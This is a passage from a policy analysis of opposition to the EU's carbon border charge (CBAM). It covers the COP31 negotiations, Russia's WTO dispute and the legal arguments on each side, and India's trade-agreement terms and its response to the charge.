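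The result also casts some doubt on the idea that developing countries raise CBAM only to extract concessions on other subjects. David Waskow of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, said at the time that trade was a "real issue" for some countries and not just a bargaining tactic. The LMDCs' request for a permanent item fits his view, since a government interested only in bargaining would have little use for an annual debate. But governments can have both motives, and Russia openly tried to tie trade to the rest of the negotiations when it issued its warning.

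### The first trade dialogue

The first of the three dialogues took place in Bonn in June 2026. Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2026) report in *Bonn climate talks* that participants discussed how trade can support climate action, how climate action can avoid harming development, and how countries could cooperate on issues that involve both trade and climate.

Many developing countries argued that trade-related climate measures raise their exporters' costs and restrict their access to markets. The Arab Group said research by the International Monetary Fund had found that CBAM could bring welfare gains to developed countries and losses to developing ones. The LMDCs attacked "extraterritorial regulatory projection by those with dominant market power". South Korea and AILAC, a group of Latin American countries that does not include Brazil, were less critical and concentrated on making such measures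 fairer and more transparent.

Jordan Dilworth of the think tank E3G said many people had expected a showdown, but governments had engaged constructively. The diplomats in charge will write up the discussion in an informal note with "no legal status". The exchange may help the EU see which parts of CBAM cause the most trouble abroad, and this could prompt changes to verification or default values, but the dialogue gives the EU no other reason to make them.

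### The EU's reply on differentiated responsibilities

The dispute is about whether the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities limits what the EU may charge at its border. The EU does not reject the principle itself, which is part of the Paris Agreement. The COP31 presidency repeated it near the top of a draft decision on 19 November 2026 (UNFCCC, *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision*, 2026).

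At COP30 the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, said that the EU was "more than happy to discuss" CBAM, but he denied that it was a unilateral trade measure and called it "part of our climate toolbox". In Bonn, EU delegates later defended trade measures on different grounds, arguing that "negative environmental externalities can emerge" if trade policy ignores sustainability. An externality is a cost that a producer imposes on others without paying for it, in this case the damage from its emissions.

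Neither argument addresses BASIC's complaint. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, which is a good reason to put a price on it, but the principle is about which countries should bear the cost.

EU officials gave a more direct answer in the airline dispute, when they argued that the principle applies to what states do at home and not to companies operating in another country's market. Under the same argument, India would remain free to choose its own climate targets, and its steelmakers would face the same carbon price as European ones only on what they sell in Europe.

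This is a reasonable defence of charging foreign goods at the border, but a weaker answer to the LMDCs' complaint about extraterritorial regulation, because a stated aim of the CBAM regulation is to get producers in other countries to cut their emissions. An exporter that depends on European customers also has less freedom than the argument implies.

The EU could take account of differentiated responsibilities in two ways. It could charge poorer countries a lower price, but their producers would then have an advantage over European ones, and production might move there to escape the full price. Or it could keep the price the same and return the revenue to the affected countries. That would reduce the losses the Arab Group complained about while preserving the incentive to cut emissions. The Commission has instead proposed using part of the revenue for European industry.

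### Trade measures and the failure at COP31

COP31 took place in Antalya, Turkey, from 9 to 22 November 2026. Another agenda dispute delayed the opening by a few hours, this time over climate finance. *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks* (Dinakar, 2026) cites officials from Kenya and Sri Lanka who said that the EU had refused to include a work programme on climate finance.

India kept up its opposition to the EU charge. In his national statement on 18 November, the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, said India was against "unilateral trade measures which penalise developing countries under the guise of climate action". According to the Hindustan Times, most of the speech was about past emissions, finance and equal access to the remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit without exceeding its temperature goal. Yadav announced no measure against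 the charge and did not make India's agreement to a final text depend on it.

The conference ended without a cover decision, the main political text, which governments had been negotiating as the "Antalya pact". The EU, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The last draft did not mention fossil fuels, although governments had agreed at COP28 in Dubai to move away from them. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) treats that omission as central to the dispute, and the news agency AFP also blamed a fossil fuel impasse in The Local's *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026).

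Sources in the conference presidency, cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, give trade a larger part in the deadlock. They said that Turkey had offered three compromise texts to bring the EU and the Arab Group together. According to them, Saudi Arabia accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier COP decisions, and the EU then objected to provisions on trade.

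If this is accurate, disagreement over trade may have prevented a deal that was otherwise close, and it was the EU that refused. But the sources are anonymous, and the presidency had an interest in showing that its compromise had nearly worked. The EU itself said it could not support a text that failed to acknowledge the role of fossil fuels in climate change.

Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, also blame the EU. They write for Third World Network, which takes a developing-country standpoint and has long criticised CBAM, so they had strong reason to emphasise any EU attempt to protect its carbon charge. Yet they attribute the collapse largely to the EU's threat to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. The EU may well have objected to the trade provisions too, but on balance the evidence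 indicates that the dispute over fossil fuels decided the outcome.

The behaviour of CBAM's opponents supports the same conclusion. Many developing countries said in the closing session that they had been willing to adopt the pact, although they thought it weak on several subjects, including the harm done by measures such as CBAM. Dinakar reports that India and China were among those ready to accept it. India, speaking for the LMDCs, regretted that the text diluted the historical responsibility of developed countries, but would not have blocked it.

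The UN climate talks work by consensus, so the strongest thing a government can do is refuse to agree. The EU did so over fossil fuels and took much of the blame for a failed summit. India and China could have made their consent conditional on language against CBAM, but they chose not to. They may have judged, sensibly, that a sentence in a non-binding text was not worth a failed conference, but their choice also shows how little they expected the talks to do about the charge.

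Governments also failed to agree on response measures, the negotiating track in which developing countries had got cross-border impacts included two years earlier. Chatterjee and Kung do not list response measures among the unfinished items to which governments applied Rule 16. It is unclear whether the argument over trade caused the failure, but the failure stalled one of the few formal channels CBAM's opponents had for examining it.

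### How far the four countries agree

The four BASIC members also belong to other negotiating groups, which have wanted different things. China and India are in the Like-Minded Developing Countries (LMDCs), South Africa is in the African Group, and Brazil negotiates with some of its neighbours as Grupo Sur. BASIC made the request in Baku under its own name, but in Belém the LMDCs put forward the proposal, although India still delivered a statement for BASIC. Brazil was running the Belém conference and had to find a compromise that the EU could also accept.

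The LMDCs' and the African Group's proposals at COP30 served different purposes. The LMDCs' recurring agenda item would have given China and India a regular occasion to put political pressure on the EU. The African Group's reporting system would have informed exporting countries about new trade measures, which is more useful to a government with few officials to follow changes in EU law. Countries adopted neither proposal, although they could have adopted both.

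The four countries also disagree about issues that matter more to the EU than trade. At COP30, President Lula of Brazil called for a roadmap away from fossil fuels, and his government took up the work after the conference declined to. The LMDCs stayed silent when Brazil presented its progress in Bonn in June 2026. Also at COP30, the African Group wanted to keep a paragraph on the risks of mining critical minerals, and China was the main opponent. These disagreements let the EU work with one BASIC member on an issue that another resists.

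Opposition to CBAM has held the group together partly because it requires little of the members. The ministers did not agree in either BASIC statement to impose tariffs on EU goods, withhold emissions data or pay for a joint legal case, and the BRICS leaders' sentence on CBAM adds no such commitment. The BASIC ministers also did not promise to refuse a separate arrangement if the EU offered one of their countries better terms. Each government can therefore keep objecting alongside the others while negotiating for itself, and Brazil has already joined the EU in a coalition on carbon markets.

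## The case at the World Trade Organization

Russia has brought the only known formal complaint against CBAM at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Brazil, China and India have questioned at the WTO whether the charge complies with trade law, and they will take part in Russia's case as third parties, which commits them to very little. By mid-October 2026, no BASIC country had filed its own case.

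### From complaint to panel

A WTO dispute begins with a request for consultations, in which the two sides are supposed to look for a settlement. If they don't reach one, the complainant can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, a meeting of all WTO members, to set up a panel, normally of three experts. The respondent can block the first request but in practice cannot block the second.

Russia requested consultations with the EU on 12 May 2025, and the WTO circulated the request a week later as dispute DS639. The EU refused on 26 May, according to the documents listed in Climate Litigation Database's *European Union and its Member States — Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*. Russia waited more than a year before asking for a panel. By that time importers were liable for the charge and the EU had adopted many of the detailed rules. Russia's economy ministry said these rules had not fixed the breaches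 and had made some worse, according to TASS's *Russia appeals to WTO to resolve dispute over EU carbon regulations*.

The EU blocked Russia's request on 24 July 2026. Russia asked again, and WTO members set up the panel on 25 September.

Eighteen members reserved third-party rights, according to the Indian newspaper Financial Express. They include Brazil, China and India, as well as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Indonesia. South Africa, which has threatened a complaint of its own, is not on the list.

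A third party receives the two sides' first written arguments, can submit its own and can address the panel. It may support either side or argue only for its preferred reading of a rule. It cannot add claims, appeal against the panel's report or retaliate if the EU loses and fails to comply. It would have to bring its own complaint to do any of those, and it remains free to do so.

Governments often reserve these rights when a case might affect them. When China challenged American tax credits for clean energy in 2024, 24 members did so, according to South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026). The 18 reservations in the CBAM case are therefore weak evidence of a coalition against the charge, especially since one came from the United Kingdom, which is about to introduce a similar charge.

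### Russia's claims and the EU's likely answers

Russia challenges almost every part of the mechanism, including the emissions method, the default values and the verification rules. The EU has not yet publicly answered each claim. In July it told WTO members that it would not discuss the details under an agenda item requested by Russia, and said only that it had designed CBAM to be even-handed and to comply with WTO rules (*EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service). The answers to each claim given here are inferred from the design of the charge and from WTO law.

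The panel will first have to decide what kind of measure CBAM is. If it is a charge on importing, the EU must keep it within the tariff limits it has promised. If it is the border equivalent of a charge that European producers also pay, the panel will mainly consider whether imports get equal treatment. Russia has claimed a breach under both interpretations.

Under the most-favoured-nation rule, the EU must treat goods from one WTO member as well as like goods from any other country. But CBAM can charge different amounts for identical steel. In the earlier example, the importer of a tonne of steel owes €64.82 in 2026, but only €42.82 if the steelworks has paid a carbon price of €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home. The importer gets no deduction if the steelworks' government cuts emissions through regulation instead. Russia argues that the EU fails to take proper account of such efforts,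 according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns*.

The EU can reply that the same formula applies to every country subject to the charge and that the total carbon cost of the two tonnes is the same. It can also argue that effective regulation lowers a plant's emissions, and therefore the charge the importer pays. But the charge falls only if the importer has verified data from the plant, because default values don't reflect that plant's own reductions.

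The national treatment rule requires the EU to treat imported goods no less favourably than like domestic ones. The EU has a good general defence, because the price of a certificate follows the price of an EU allowance and the importer's bill takes account of the free allowances that European plants receive. Russia has a stronger case on the details. A European steelworks can save or sell allowances it does not need, while an importer cannot trade CBAM certificates. European producers are also never charged on the basis of a default emissions value with a mark-up. The EU would have to show that such differences are necessary to apply the same carbon price to factories its inspectors cannot visit.

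The dispute over bound tariffs, the maximum duties each member has promised not to exceed, is more technical. WTO law lets a country collect a charge at the border if it is equivalent to an internal tax on a like product. But the EU requires steelworks to hold emissions allowances, which some buy and others get free, rather than taxing steel by the tonne. No WTO ruling has settled whether a border charge can count as equivalent to a carbon market.

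Russia also claims that CBAM breaks the general ban on import restrictions and the WTO's rules on import licences. Only an authorised declarant can bring in covered goods, and other importers cannot do so by paying more. The EU can answer that it sets no limit on quantities and that any firm meeting the conditions can apply. Russia's claim looks weaker than the two about discrimination, unless Russia can show that the EU refuses authorisations unfairly or delays them so long that trade stops.

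The last main claim concerns the EU's carbon market. WTO rules prohibit subsidies that depend on exports, even if exporting is only one of several conditions. Garg (2026), in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, explains how exports affect the EU's decisions on free allocation. An industry counts as at risk of carbon leakage if an indicator combining its trade intensity with its emissions per euro of value added exceeds 0.2. Trade intensity is imports plus exports relative to the size of the European market.

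Suppose an industry's imports equal 8% of the market and its exports 12%, and it emits 1.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per euro of value added. Its score is 0.20 × 1.2, or 0.24, so it qualifies. Without the exports, the score would be about 0.10 and the industry would not qualify, which illustrates Russia's case.

The EU can point out that an industry with imports of 20% and no exports would get the same 0.24. A plant's free allowances also depend on what it makes, regardless of where it sells the goods. These points make the claim hard to win, although the panel would still have to decide whether free allowances are a subsidy.

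A win could also hurt other exporters. If a ruling forced the EU to end free allocation for steel at once, the matching reduction in the CBAM charge would end too, and the charge in the example would rise from €64.82 to €165. Exporters might not lose sales to European steelworks, which would face the same higher cost, but the BASIC countries have been asking for relief, and this would increase the charge.

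### The environmental exceptions

Even if CBAM breaks a rule on trade in goods, the EU can defend it under Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main WTO treaty on goods. The article allows measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. It also allows measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, if the country also restricts its own production or consumption. The EU's carbon market should help it meet that condition.

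The EU would need to show that CBAM serves the climate and not just its steel industry. BAFU (2022), a legal opinion on the website of Switzerland's environment office, quotes the Commission's explanation that the mechanism is meant to stop rising emissions abroad from cancelling out European cuts. Russia denies this, arguing in its request that the policies "do not concern a genuine environmental measure" (quoted in S&P Global's *Russia targets EU carbon policies in WTO showdown*, 2025). The panel is unlikely to accept that CBAM has no environmental purpose, because its cost to importers rises with emissions.

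Article XX also has an opening condition, known as the chapeau. A country must not apply its measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that amounts to a disguised restriction on trade. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals against panel reports, used this condition to rule against an American ban on shrimp caught without protection for sea turtles. The ban had a legitimate aim, but the United States had insisted that other countries adopt essentially its own programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then agreed to accept programmes that were comparably effective, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

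CBAM compares quite well with the original shrimp ban in one respect, because a clean plant's exports can face a lower charge whatever its government's climate policy. But the EU gives a deduction only for an explicit carbon price, even if another policy cuts emissions just as much. The EU would also weaken its defence if it gave the United States the "additional flexibilities" it promised in August 2025 and refused them to other countries.

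The shrimp ruling may matter most to the third parties. The Appellate Body said that applying one standard to countries in different conditions, without asking whether it suits them, can be discrimination. Brazil, China and India could use this to bring the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities into the case, although the WTO agreements do not contain it in that form. Russia is badly placed to make this argument itself.

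De Stefano (2026), in *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, judges the charge compatible with WTO law overall but weak on differentiated responsibilities. The panel could therefore accept a carbon charge at the border and still find fault with how the EU treats poorer countries.

The exceptions are much less certain to help with the subsidy claim. They are in the GATT, while the ban on export subsidies is in a separate agreement with no environmental exception of its own.

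### The argument from the war

In July, the EU objected mainly that Russia, while waging war on Ukraine in breach of international law, could not expect to rely on WTO rules for better access to the EU market. To protect its "essential security interests", the EU had in effect suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia. It added that it had suspended one of its own cases against Russia because of the war and had not pursued another.

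The phrase "essential security interests" comes from the GATT's security exception, which covers action taken in time of war. In 2019, in a case Ukraine brought against Russia, a panel held that it could review a government's use of the exception, and it accepted Russia's defence. The EU may find the exception harder to use for CBAM, which applies to steel from India as well as Russia and which the EU adopted for reasons unrelated to the war. The EU would therefore probably have to argue that it owes Russia no equal treatment on the goods concerned.

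If the panel accepted such an argument, it might dismiss Russia's complaint without deciding whether CBAM is lawful for other countries. India or Brazil would then have spent years as a third party and learned almost nothing about its own rights. The EU could not use the war argument against a complaint by either of them.

The EU has since agreed to take part in the proceedings to show support for the multilateral trading system, according to EFE's *La OMC crea un panel para dirimir la disputa UE-Rusia*. The EU can still raise the war before the panel.

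Russia has limited trade at stake because EU sanctions already restrict its exports, though its ministry says CBAM affects Russian materials used in goods that other countries sell to Europe. The ministry also said at the outset that the complaint was partly meant to discourage other countries from adopting similar measures, according to Interfax's *Russia's WTO case against EU over carbon border mechanism* (2025).

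### Objections in WTO committees

The BASIC countries have mostly made their case in WTO committees, where any member can criticise another's trade policy but the committees cannot issue rulings. By 2025, three of them had raised objections to CBAM in the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods, according to Squire Patton Boggs. Brazil said repeatedly that CBAM was not fully consistent with the EU's international obligations and passed rich countries' climate costs on to developing ones. India went further and called it unjustifiable discrimination and an arbitrary or disguised restriction on trade, which is close to the wording of the chapeau. China said more cautiously that the charge "may" violate the rule against discrimination, and urged the EU to make it more transparent and keep it consistent with WTO rules.

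Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Paraguay and Turkey also raised doubts, so unease about CBAM extends well beyond BASIC and includes some rich countries.

Many developing countries have also opposed the charge in the Committee on Trade and Environment, according to *WTO: Talks on trade-related climate measures amid rising tensions* (Kanth, 2026). But the agenda for the committee's informal session on 28 September 2026, three days after the panel was set up, was largely about how to work under such measures. Officials and companies were to discuss how different methods of counting emissions could work together, and where exporters could reuse data they already collect at home.

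People familiar with the meeting told Kanth, who writes for Third World Network, that this agenda missed the concrete problems that unilateral measures cause for poorer countries. The agenda could still help exporters. A steelworks in India or Brazil would save money if the EU accepted the data the plant already reports to its own government, whether or not CBAM is legal.

### Indonesia's experience with palm oil

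Indonesia has gone much further than the BASIC countries in using the WTO against an EU environmental rule. In December 2019 it complained about EU limits on counting fuel made from palm oil towards renewable energy targets. A panel found fault with parts of the EU's rules in January 2025, and the EU accepted that it had to comply.

In March 2026 Indonesia said the EU had failed to do so and asked for permission to retaliate by suspending trade concessions to the EU. The EU objected to the proposed level of retaliation and sent the matter to arbitration, as recorded in *EU Statements as Delivered at the Special DSB Meeting, 19 March 2026*. Under WTO rules, Indonesia cannot retaliate during the arbitration.

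Three weeks later, on 10 April, the Commission adopted amendments to the palm oil rules. It must have been preparing them before Indonesia's request, so the threat may have affected the timing more than the content. Third World Network reported that Indonesia later disputed that the EU was complying, as did Malaysia, which had won a similar case. On 8 July the European Parliament objected to the amendments, so they could not take effect by early September as planned. The EU told the WTO that month that it was considering what to do.

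More than six and a half years after complaining, Indonesia had a favourable ruling and a pending claim to retaliate. The Commission had rewritten its rules, but no amended EU rule was in force. That is a poor result for exporters who needed relief quickly, though it is more than any joint statement against CBAM has produced. Similarly, a successful case against CBAM would probably push the EU to correct its default values or deduction rules but leave the charge itself in place.

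Indonesia did worse in another case, in which it challenged EU duties on its biodiesel. The panel reported in August 2025, and the EU then appealed (Bahamas Trade Info's *EU appeals dispute panel report regarding duties on imports of biodiesel* (2025)). The Appellate Body has no members to hear the appeal, so the report is not binding.

### Why the BASIC countries have not sued

The obstacles to a WTO case are well documented. The evidence that they explain the BASIC countries' restraint is mostly circumstantial.

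Delay is one obstacle. In China's case against the American tax credits, the panel published its report 16 months after it was established. At the same pace, the CBAM panel would report in late January 2028, four months after importers are due to settle their first annual bills. WTO rulings normally require a country to change its rules for the future, not to refund what importers have already paid. Countries may therefore expect little from a case, but the delay is also a reason to start one early, so it cannot fully explain why none of the four had done so.

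More seriously, the Appellate Body has been unable to guarantee a hearing since December 2019 because the United States refuses to let members fill its vacancies. The United States blocked appointments for the hundredth time at the meeting that set up the CBAM panel. Squire Patton Boggs expect Russia's case to have few practical consequences because either side can appeal "into the void" and leave the panel's report unenforceable. India faces the same risk.

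China and Brazil can still have appeals heard in disputes with the EU, because all three belong to an interim arrangement whose members agree to let arbitrators hear them. China has already used the arrangement in its complaint about EU duties on Chinese electric cars. The two sides agreed appeal procedures in July 2025, according to USTR's *Definitive Countervailing Duties on New Battery Electric Vehicles from China*, a case summary from the US trade department. China also obtained a panel against India in June 2026. So neither the state of the WTO courts nor a general reluctance to litigate explains why China has not sued over CBAM.

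China may expect to lose, or to win only on details. De Stefano's assessment makes that a reasonable fear, although no government has publicly given it as a reason. A ruling in the EU's favour would also help the United Kingdom and any other country that wanted to introduce a similar charge. Until a panel rules, critics can keep saying in committees and joint statements that CBAM is illegal.

The four governments may also want to keep the option of imposing their own border charges. As their carbon prices rise, their steelmakers will start to complain about cheaper imports from countries without a carbon price. A broad ruling of the kind Russia wants would make it harder to address that problem with a border charge. This too is an inference, and for now a fairly speculative one, because carbon prices in all four countries are still low enough that leakage is a small problem.

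Negotiation is the best-documented alternative to suing, at least for India. Squire Patton Boggs noted reports that India had considered a complaint, and thought the EU might voluntarily adjust CBAM to secure trade agreements with India and others. India has since negotiated terms on the charge in its trade agreement with the EU. A person familiar with that agreement told Kanth that the EU was using market access to get CBAM accepted "through the backdoor". The source is anonymous and the account is hostile to the EU, but a government that has just obtained concessions has less reason to risk them by suing.

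Russia's complaint gives China, India, Brazil and South Africa one more reason to wait, since they can now see how a panel interprets the rules while Russia does most of the legal work. But it cannot explain why they waited before May 2025, when the CBAM regulation was already two years old.

The BASIC countries could have filed a joint complaint against CBAM, as India did with Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand against the American shrimp ban in 1996. This would have let them share the legal costs and, as complainants, argue for differentiated responsibilities in a case unconnected to the dispute over Ukraine.

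## India: threats of retaliation, a trade agreement and a new carbon market

India has not filed a complaint against CBAM but has negotiated over it directly with the EU. In the trade agreement they concluded in January 2026, the EU kept CBAM intact but promised India any flexibility it gives to others. India's commerce minister was still hinting at retaliation in October 2026, apparently without any measure to back up the threat. Indian officials have also been setting up a carbon market that could reduce the charge on India's exports.

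### What India has at stake

CBAM exposes India's iron and steel industry far more than its economy as a whole. India's exports to the EU of goods that CBAM covers equal only 0.2% of its GDP, according to an estimate by the Centre for Social and Economic Progress (CSEP), an Indian think tank, cited by ETV Bharat. Iron and steel account for 90% of these exports, which make up about a tenth of India's goods exports to the EU.

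Indian steel is also unusually carbon-intensive. A former director of the Steel Authority of India told S&P Global that coal-based blast furnaces produce 70 to 80% of it. Electric furnaces that melt scrap emit far less, but scrap makes up only about 20% of the raw material for Indian steelmaking. According to The Indian Express, Indian producers complain that the EU is moving to restrict its scrap exports while charging them for carbon.

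The Global Trade Research Initiative (GTRI), another Indian think tank, estimates that CBAM will amount to a tax of 20 to 35% on some of the metals India sells to the EU. The newspapers that quote this figure give no method for it, but it can be roughly checked with the CBAM formula. A tonne of steel with emissions of 2.4 tonnes, the middle of the Indian range, would incur a charge of about €80 in 2026 at a certificate price of €75. Assuming the steel sells for €650 a tonne, the charge is 12% of the price. In 2034, at the same prices, it would be €180, or 28%. GTRI's range looks closer to the 2034 charge than to the 2026 one, although a producer without verified data may already face a higher bill.

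An Indian exporter's disadvantage is smaller than its carbon bill, because its competitors pay for carbon too. A foreign supplier with emissions at the world average of 1.92 tonnes would owe about €44 in 2026, €36 less than the Indian exporter. A European plant emitting exactly the EU benchmark would pay about €77 less than the Indian exporter. Neither gap would change by 2034 if the carbon price stayed the same, because withdrawing free allocation adds the same amount to everyone's costs. On these assumptions, an Indian steelmaker would have to cut its price by 6 to 12% to match its competitors.

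That is well below GTRI's other estimate, that exporters must cut prices by 15 to 22%. Dirtier plants, default values and the cost of verification could explain some of the difference. It is unclear whether exporters have already made these cuts. *India's carbon market gathers pace as export markets raise cost of business* (Keshari, 2026) reports that the cuts have happened since January, while ETV Bharat presents them as a forecast.

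Trade figures don't settle the matter either. In the financial year that ended in March 2025, Indian firms sold $5.8 billion of steel and aluminium to the EU, 24.4% less than a year earlier, according to CarbonCopy's *The EU-India FTA*. At that time importers had to report emissions but didn't have to pay for them. The EU's steel quotas add a complication in 2026, because India can sell only 1.9 million tonnes a year before extra duties apply. Chandan Steel, the Gujarat producer that lost some smaller European customers, told Das that inquiries had also fallen. It blames the paperwork as much as the cost. The firm exports about two-thirds of its output, so it has more to lose than most steelmakers.

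### Threats without retaliation

Piyush Goyal, India's commerce and industry minister, attacked CBAM at a conference in Berlin in October 2026. He said that if one country brings in a regulation that shuts out another, "they'll bring in two regulations, which will hurt your businesses" (Financial Express, 2026). He did not say which regulations India might introduce, or when.

Goyal spent most of the speech arguing that Europe was harming itself by making its ports, motorways and water pipes more expensive and its carmakers less competitive through CBAM, steel duties and other rules. This fits poorly with the complaint that Indian exporters have to absorb the charge, because the more CBAM raises the price of steel in Europe, the less of the charge they absorb.

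India also seems to have taken a hard line in private. According to Argus Media, a senior EU official told reporters that Indian negotiators began with a "very radical" stance on the charge. But no Indian countermeasure against CBAM appears to have taken effect. Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* still treated a trade war as a risk on 6 November 2026, and India's environment minister announced no measure at COP31 later that month. India is only a third party in the WTO case.

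In 2012 the Indian government told airlines to withhold their emissions data from the EU, but it is now helping steelmakers supply theirs. ETV Bharat reports that the commerce department is training exporters, working on steel emissions data and the accreditation of verifiers, and planning financial help for smaller firms. A boycott would not have worked this time, because the EU can use default values when exporters don't supply data.

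The trade agreement gave India another reason for restraint. CBAM affects about a tenth of what India sells to the EU, and a trade war over it would have endangered better access for the rest. India faced a similar choice in 2012, when its boycott threatened trade talks with the EU, but the agreement was much further from completion then.

### A levy on exports alone

India could in principle try to keep the CBAM money by charging its own levy on steel bound for Europe. If the EU deducted the levy in full, the Indian treasury would collect €64.82 on the example tonne of steel in 2026 and the importer would owe the EU nothing. The levy would not apply to steel sold to Indian builders and carmakers.

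*A voluntary export fee (VEF) on pollution* (Patnaik, Wiley and Schrag, 2026) sets out such a scheme for the United States in some detail. US exporters could choose to pay their own government a fee equal to the CBAM charge. The money would go into a fund for cleaner manufacturing, and only firms that had paid the fee could apply to it. The fee would have to be voluntary because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

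Patnaik and his co-authors saw two weaknesses in their proposal. The EU might regard grants from the fund as a disguised refund. It might also reason that the same steel would have escaped the fee if sold at home, so the scheme contained an implied rebate. They wrote in April 2026, before the Commission had published even a draft of its deduction rules.

Under the final rules, a carbon price is deductible only if it is compulsory and also applies to goods sold at home. The American proposal meets neither condition. India could make its levy compulsory, but a levy on exports alone would fail the second condition. The importer would then get no deduction, and the levy would hurt Indian exporters because the steel in the example would be charged twice, €64.82 in India and €64.82 in the EU.

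### What India obtained in the trade agreement

The EU and India concluded their trade negotiations on 27 January 2026, almost two decades after they began. India's commerce ministry acknowledged the same day that it had won no exemption from CBAM. An official of India's commerce department described CBAM as one of the most extensively negotiated parts of the deal, according to Apparel Resources' *India-EU FTA sets framework to address CBAM challenges*.

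The terms are in a short annex, *Annex 14-A Carbon Border Adjustment Measures* (2026), which India's Department of Commerce published in February with the rest of the provisional text. The main concession, in Article 2, requires each side to treat the other's goods no less favourably than like goods from other countries "as regards any flexibilities granted in the implementation" of its carbon border measures.

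India already has a similar right as a WTO member, but the EU could appeal a WTO ruling to a body that has no judges. The annex instead refers to a Rapid Reaction Mechanism in another chapter of the agreement. ELP's *India EU FTA Update* (2026), a law firm's note, describes this mechanism as an expedited procedure. The clause will bind the EU only after both sides have signed the agreement and completed their procedures for bringing it into force.

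The word "implementation" may limit what India can claim. CBAM exempts countries whose carbon markets are fully linked to the EU's. If the United Kingdom obtained an exemption by linking its market, India could not easily demand the same, because the EU would say it was applying a condition in the law rather than granting flexibility. The wording would much more clearly cover a lower mark-up on default values or a longer deadline for one country's exporters.

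Article 3 sets up a technical dialogue in which the two sides will discuss default values and whether the EU could take into account a carbon price paid in India. They will also explore whether each could recognise the bodies that accredit the other's verifiers. Recognition would let European customers rely on verifiers accredited in India. This would matter most to small exporters, for whom a fixed verification fee is a large cost per tonne. But the article commits the EU only to discuss these subjects. Under Article 4, the EU "shall endeavour" to support India's emission cuts, including by mobilising finance.

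Indian officials described a stronger protection. On the day the talks ended, an official said that India could rebalance its rights if CBAM impaired the benefits of the agreement, according to ThePrint's *CBAM concessions if given by EU to others will also apply* (2026). Millennium Post's *CBAM concessions if given by EU to others will also apply* adds that a "non-violation" clause lets India seek consultations and corrective action if future EU measures nullify what it was promised. Such a clause lets a government complain about a measure that breaks no rule but cancels a gain it had bargained for.

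The planned extension of CBAM to 417 downstream products could test the agreement. If the agreement removed a tariff on an Indian machine part and the EU then put a carbon charge on it, the Indian exporter might be no better off. But the EU could fairly reply that the Commission proposed the extension in December 2025, a month before the talks ended, so India could have taken it into account in the negotiations. The annex contains no right to rebalance, so India would have to rely on the agreement's general provisions.

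Both governments can claim some success. The EU kept its charge and got India to agree to cooperation that includes helping industries comply with it. A person familiar with the agreement complained to Kanth that the EU was getting CBAM accepted through the back door, and the cooperation gives that complaint some support. India secured a promise of equal treatment without withdrawing its objections. Because the clause binds both sides, it would also apply to any carbon charge India put on imports from the EU.

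The promise may turn out to be worth nothing, because its value depends on whether the EU gives flexibilities to other countries (World Trade Institute, *India* analysis of the agreement). Jochen Flasbarth, a state secretary in the German government, said in February 2026 that the EU would not give way to American pressure, "so India can be sure there will be no exceptions" (Metro Vaartha). If he is right, neither India nor its competitors will get any relief.

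### How American pressure could help India

India hopes to share in the "additional flexibilities" that the EU promised the United States in August 2025. The EU did not say what these would be. A senior Indian official told The Indian Express that India's clause could secure the same concessions for Indian industry.

On 8 October 2026, the US Trade Representative invited comments by 9 November on how CBAM and its planned extension affect American companies, and asked "whether and what enforcement action may be appropriate". *USTR Seeks Business Input On The EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, describes only a request for comments that will inform further talks with the EU, though Indian newspapers called it an investigation. The United States normally opens a formal investigation of a trading partner's practices before it retaliates, and a request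 of this kind can help prepare for one.

India's clause would apply only if the EU then gave American goods something that Indian goods did not get. A change for every country would cover India anyway, as the 50-tonne exemption did in 2025. If the EU dropped the mark-up on default values for American steel alone, India could ask for the same. In the earlier example of a 10% mark-up, removing it would save the importer €16.50 per tonne.

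Patnaik and his co-authors suggested that the EU's promise of flexibility might extend to accepting their export fee. The November rules now block this, but if the EU made an exception for the United States, India would have a strong claim to similar treatment for a levy on its own exports. American pressure could therefore reopen the cheapest route to a deduction. But the EU would expect India to make the same demand, which would give it a strong reason to refuse the Americans.

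But India and the United States want different things. Patnaik and his co-authors cite estimates that CBAM charges on American goods will total only $300 million to $400 million a year, or 2 to 3% of the expected revenue. American steelmaking is relatively clean, so its producers complain mainly about data, verification and default values. Indian exporters share these complaints, but their larger problem is the carbon emitted in making their steel. Any concession designed for American producers would probably do more to reduce Indian exporters' paperwork than their charges.

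The Commission has given little sign of yielding. When the US ambassador to the EU called CBAM protectionist in August 2026, a spokesperson replied that it applied equally to all countries, according to S&P Global's *Brussels defends CBAM after US ambassador's protectionism claim* (2026). India's clause becomes less useful the more firmly the Commission holds to that position.

### How the Carbon Credit Trading Scheme works

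India's own carbon price is to come from the Carbon Credit Trading Scheme, which the power ministry established in 2023. The Bureau of Energy Efficiency, a government agency, runs the scheme. The electricity regulator oversees trading, and the national grid operator keeps the register of credits.

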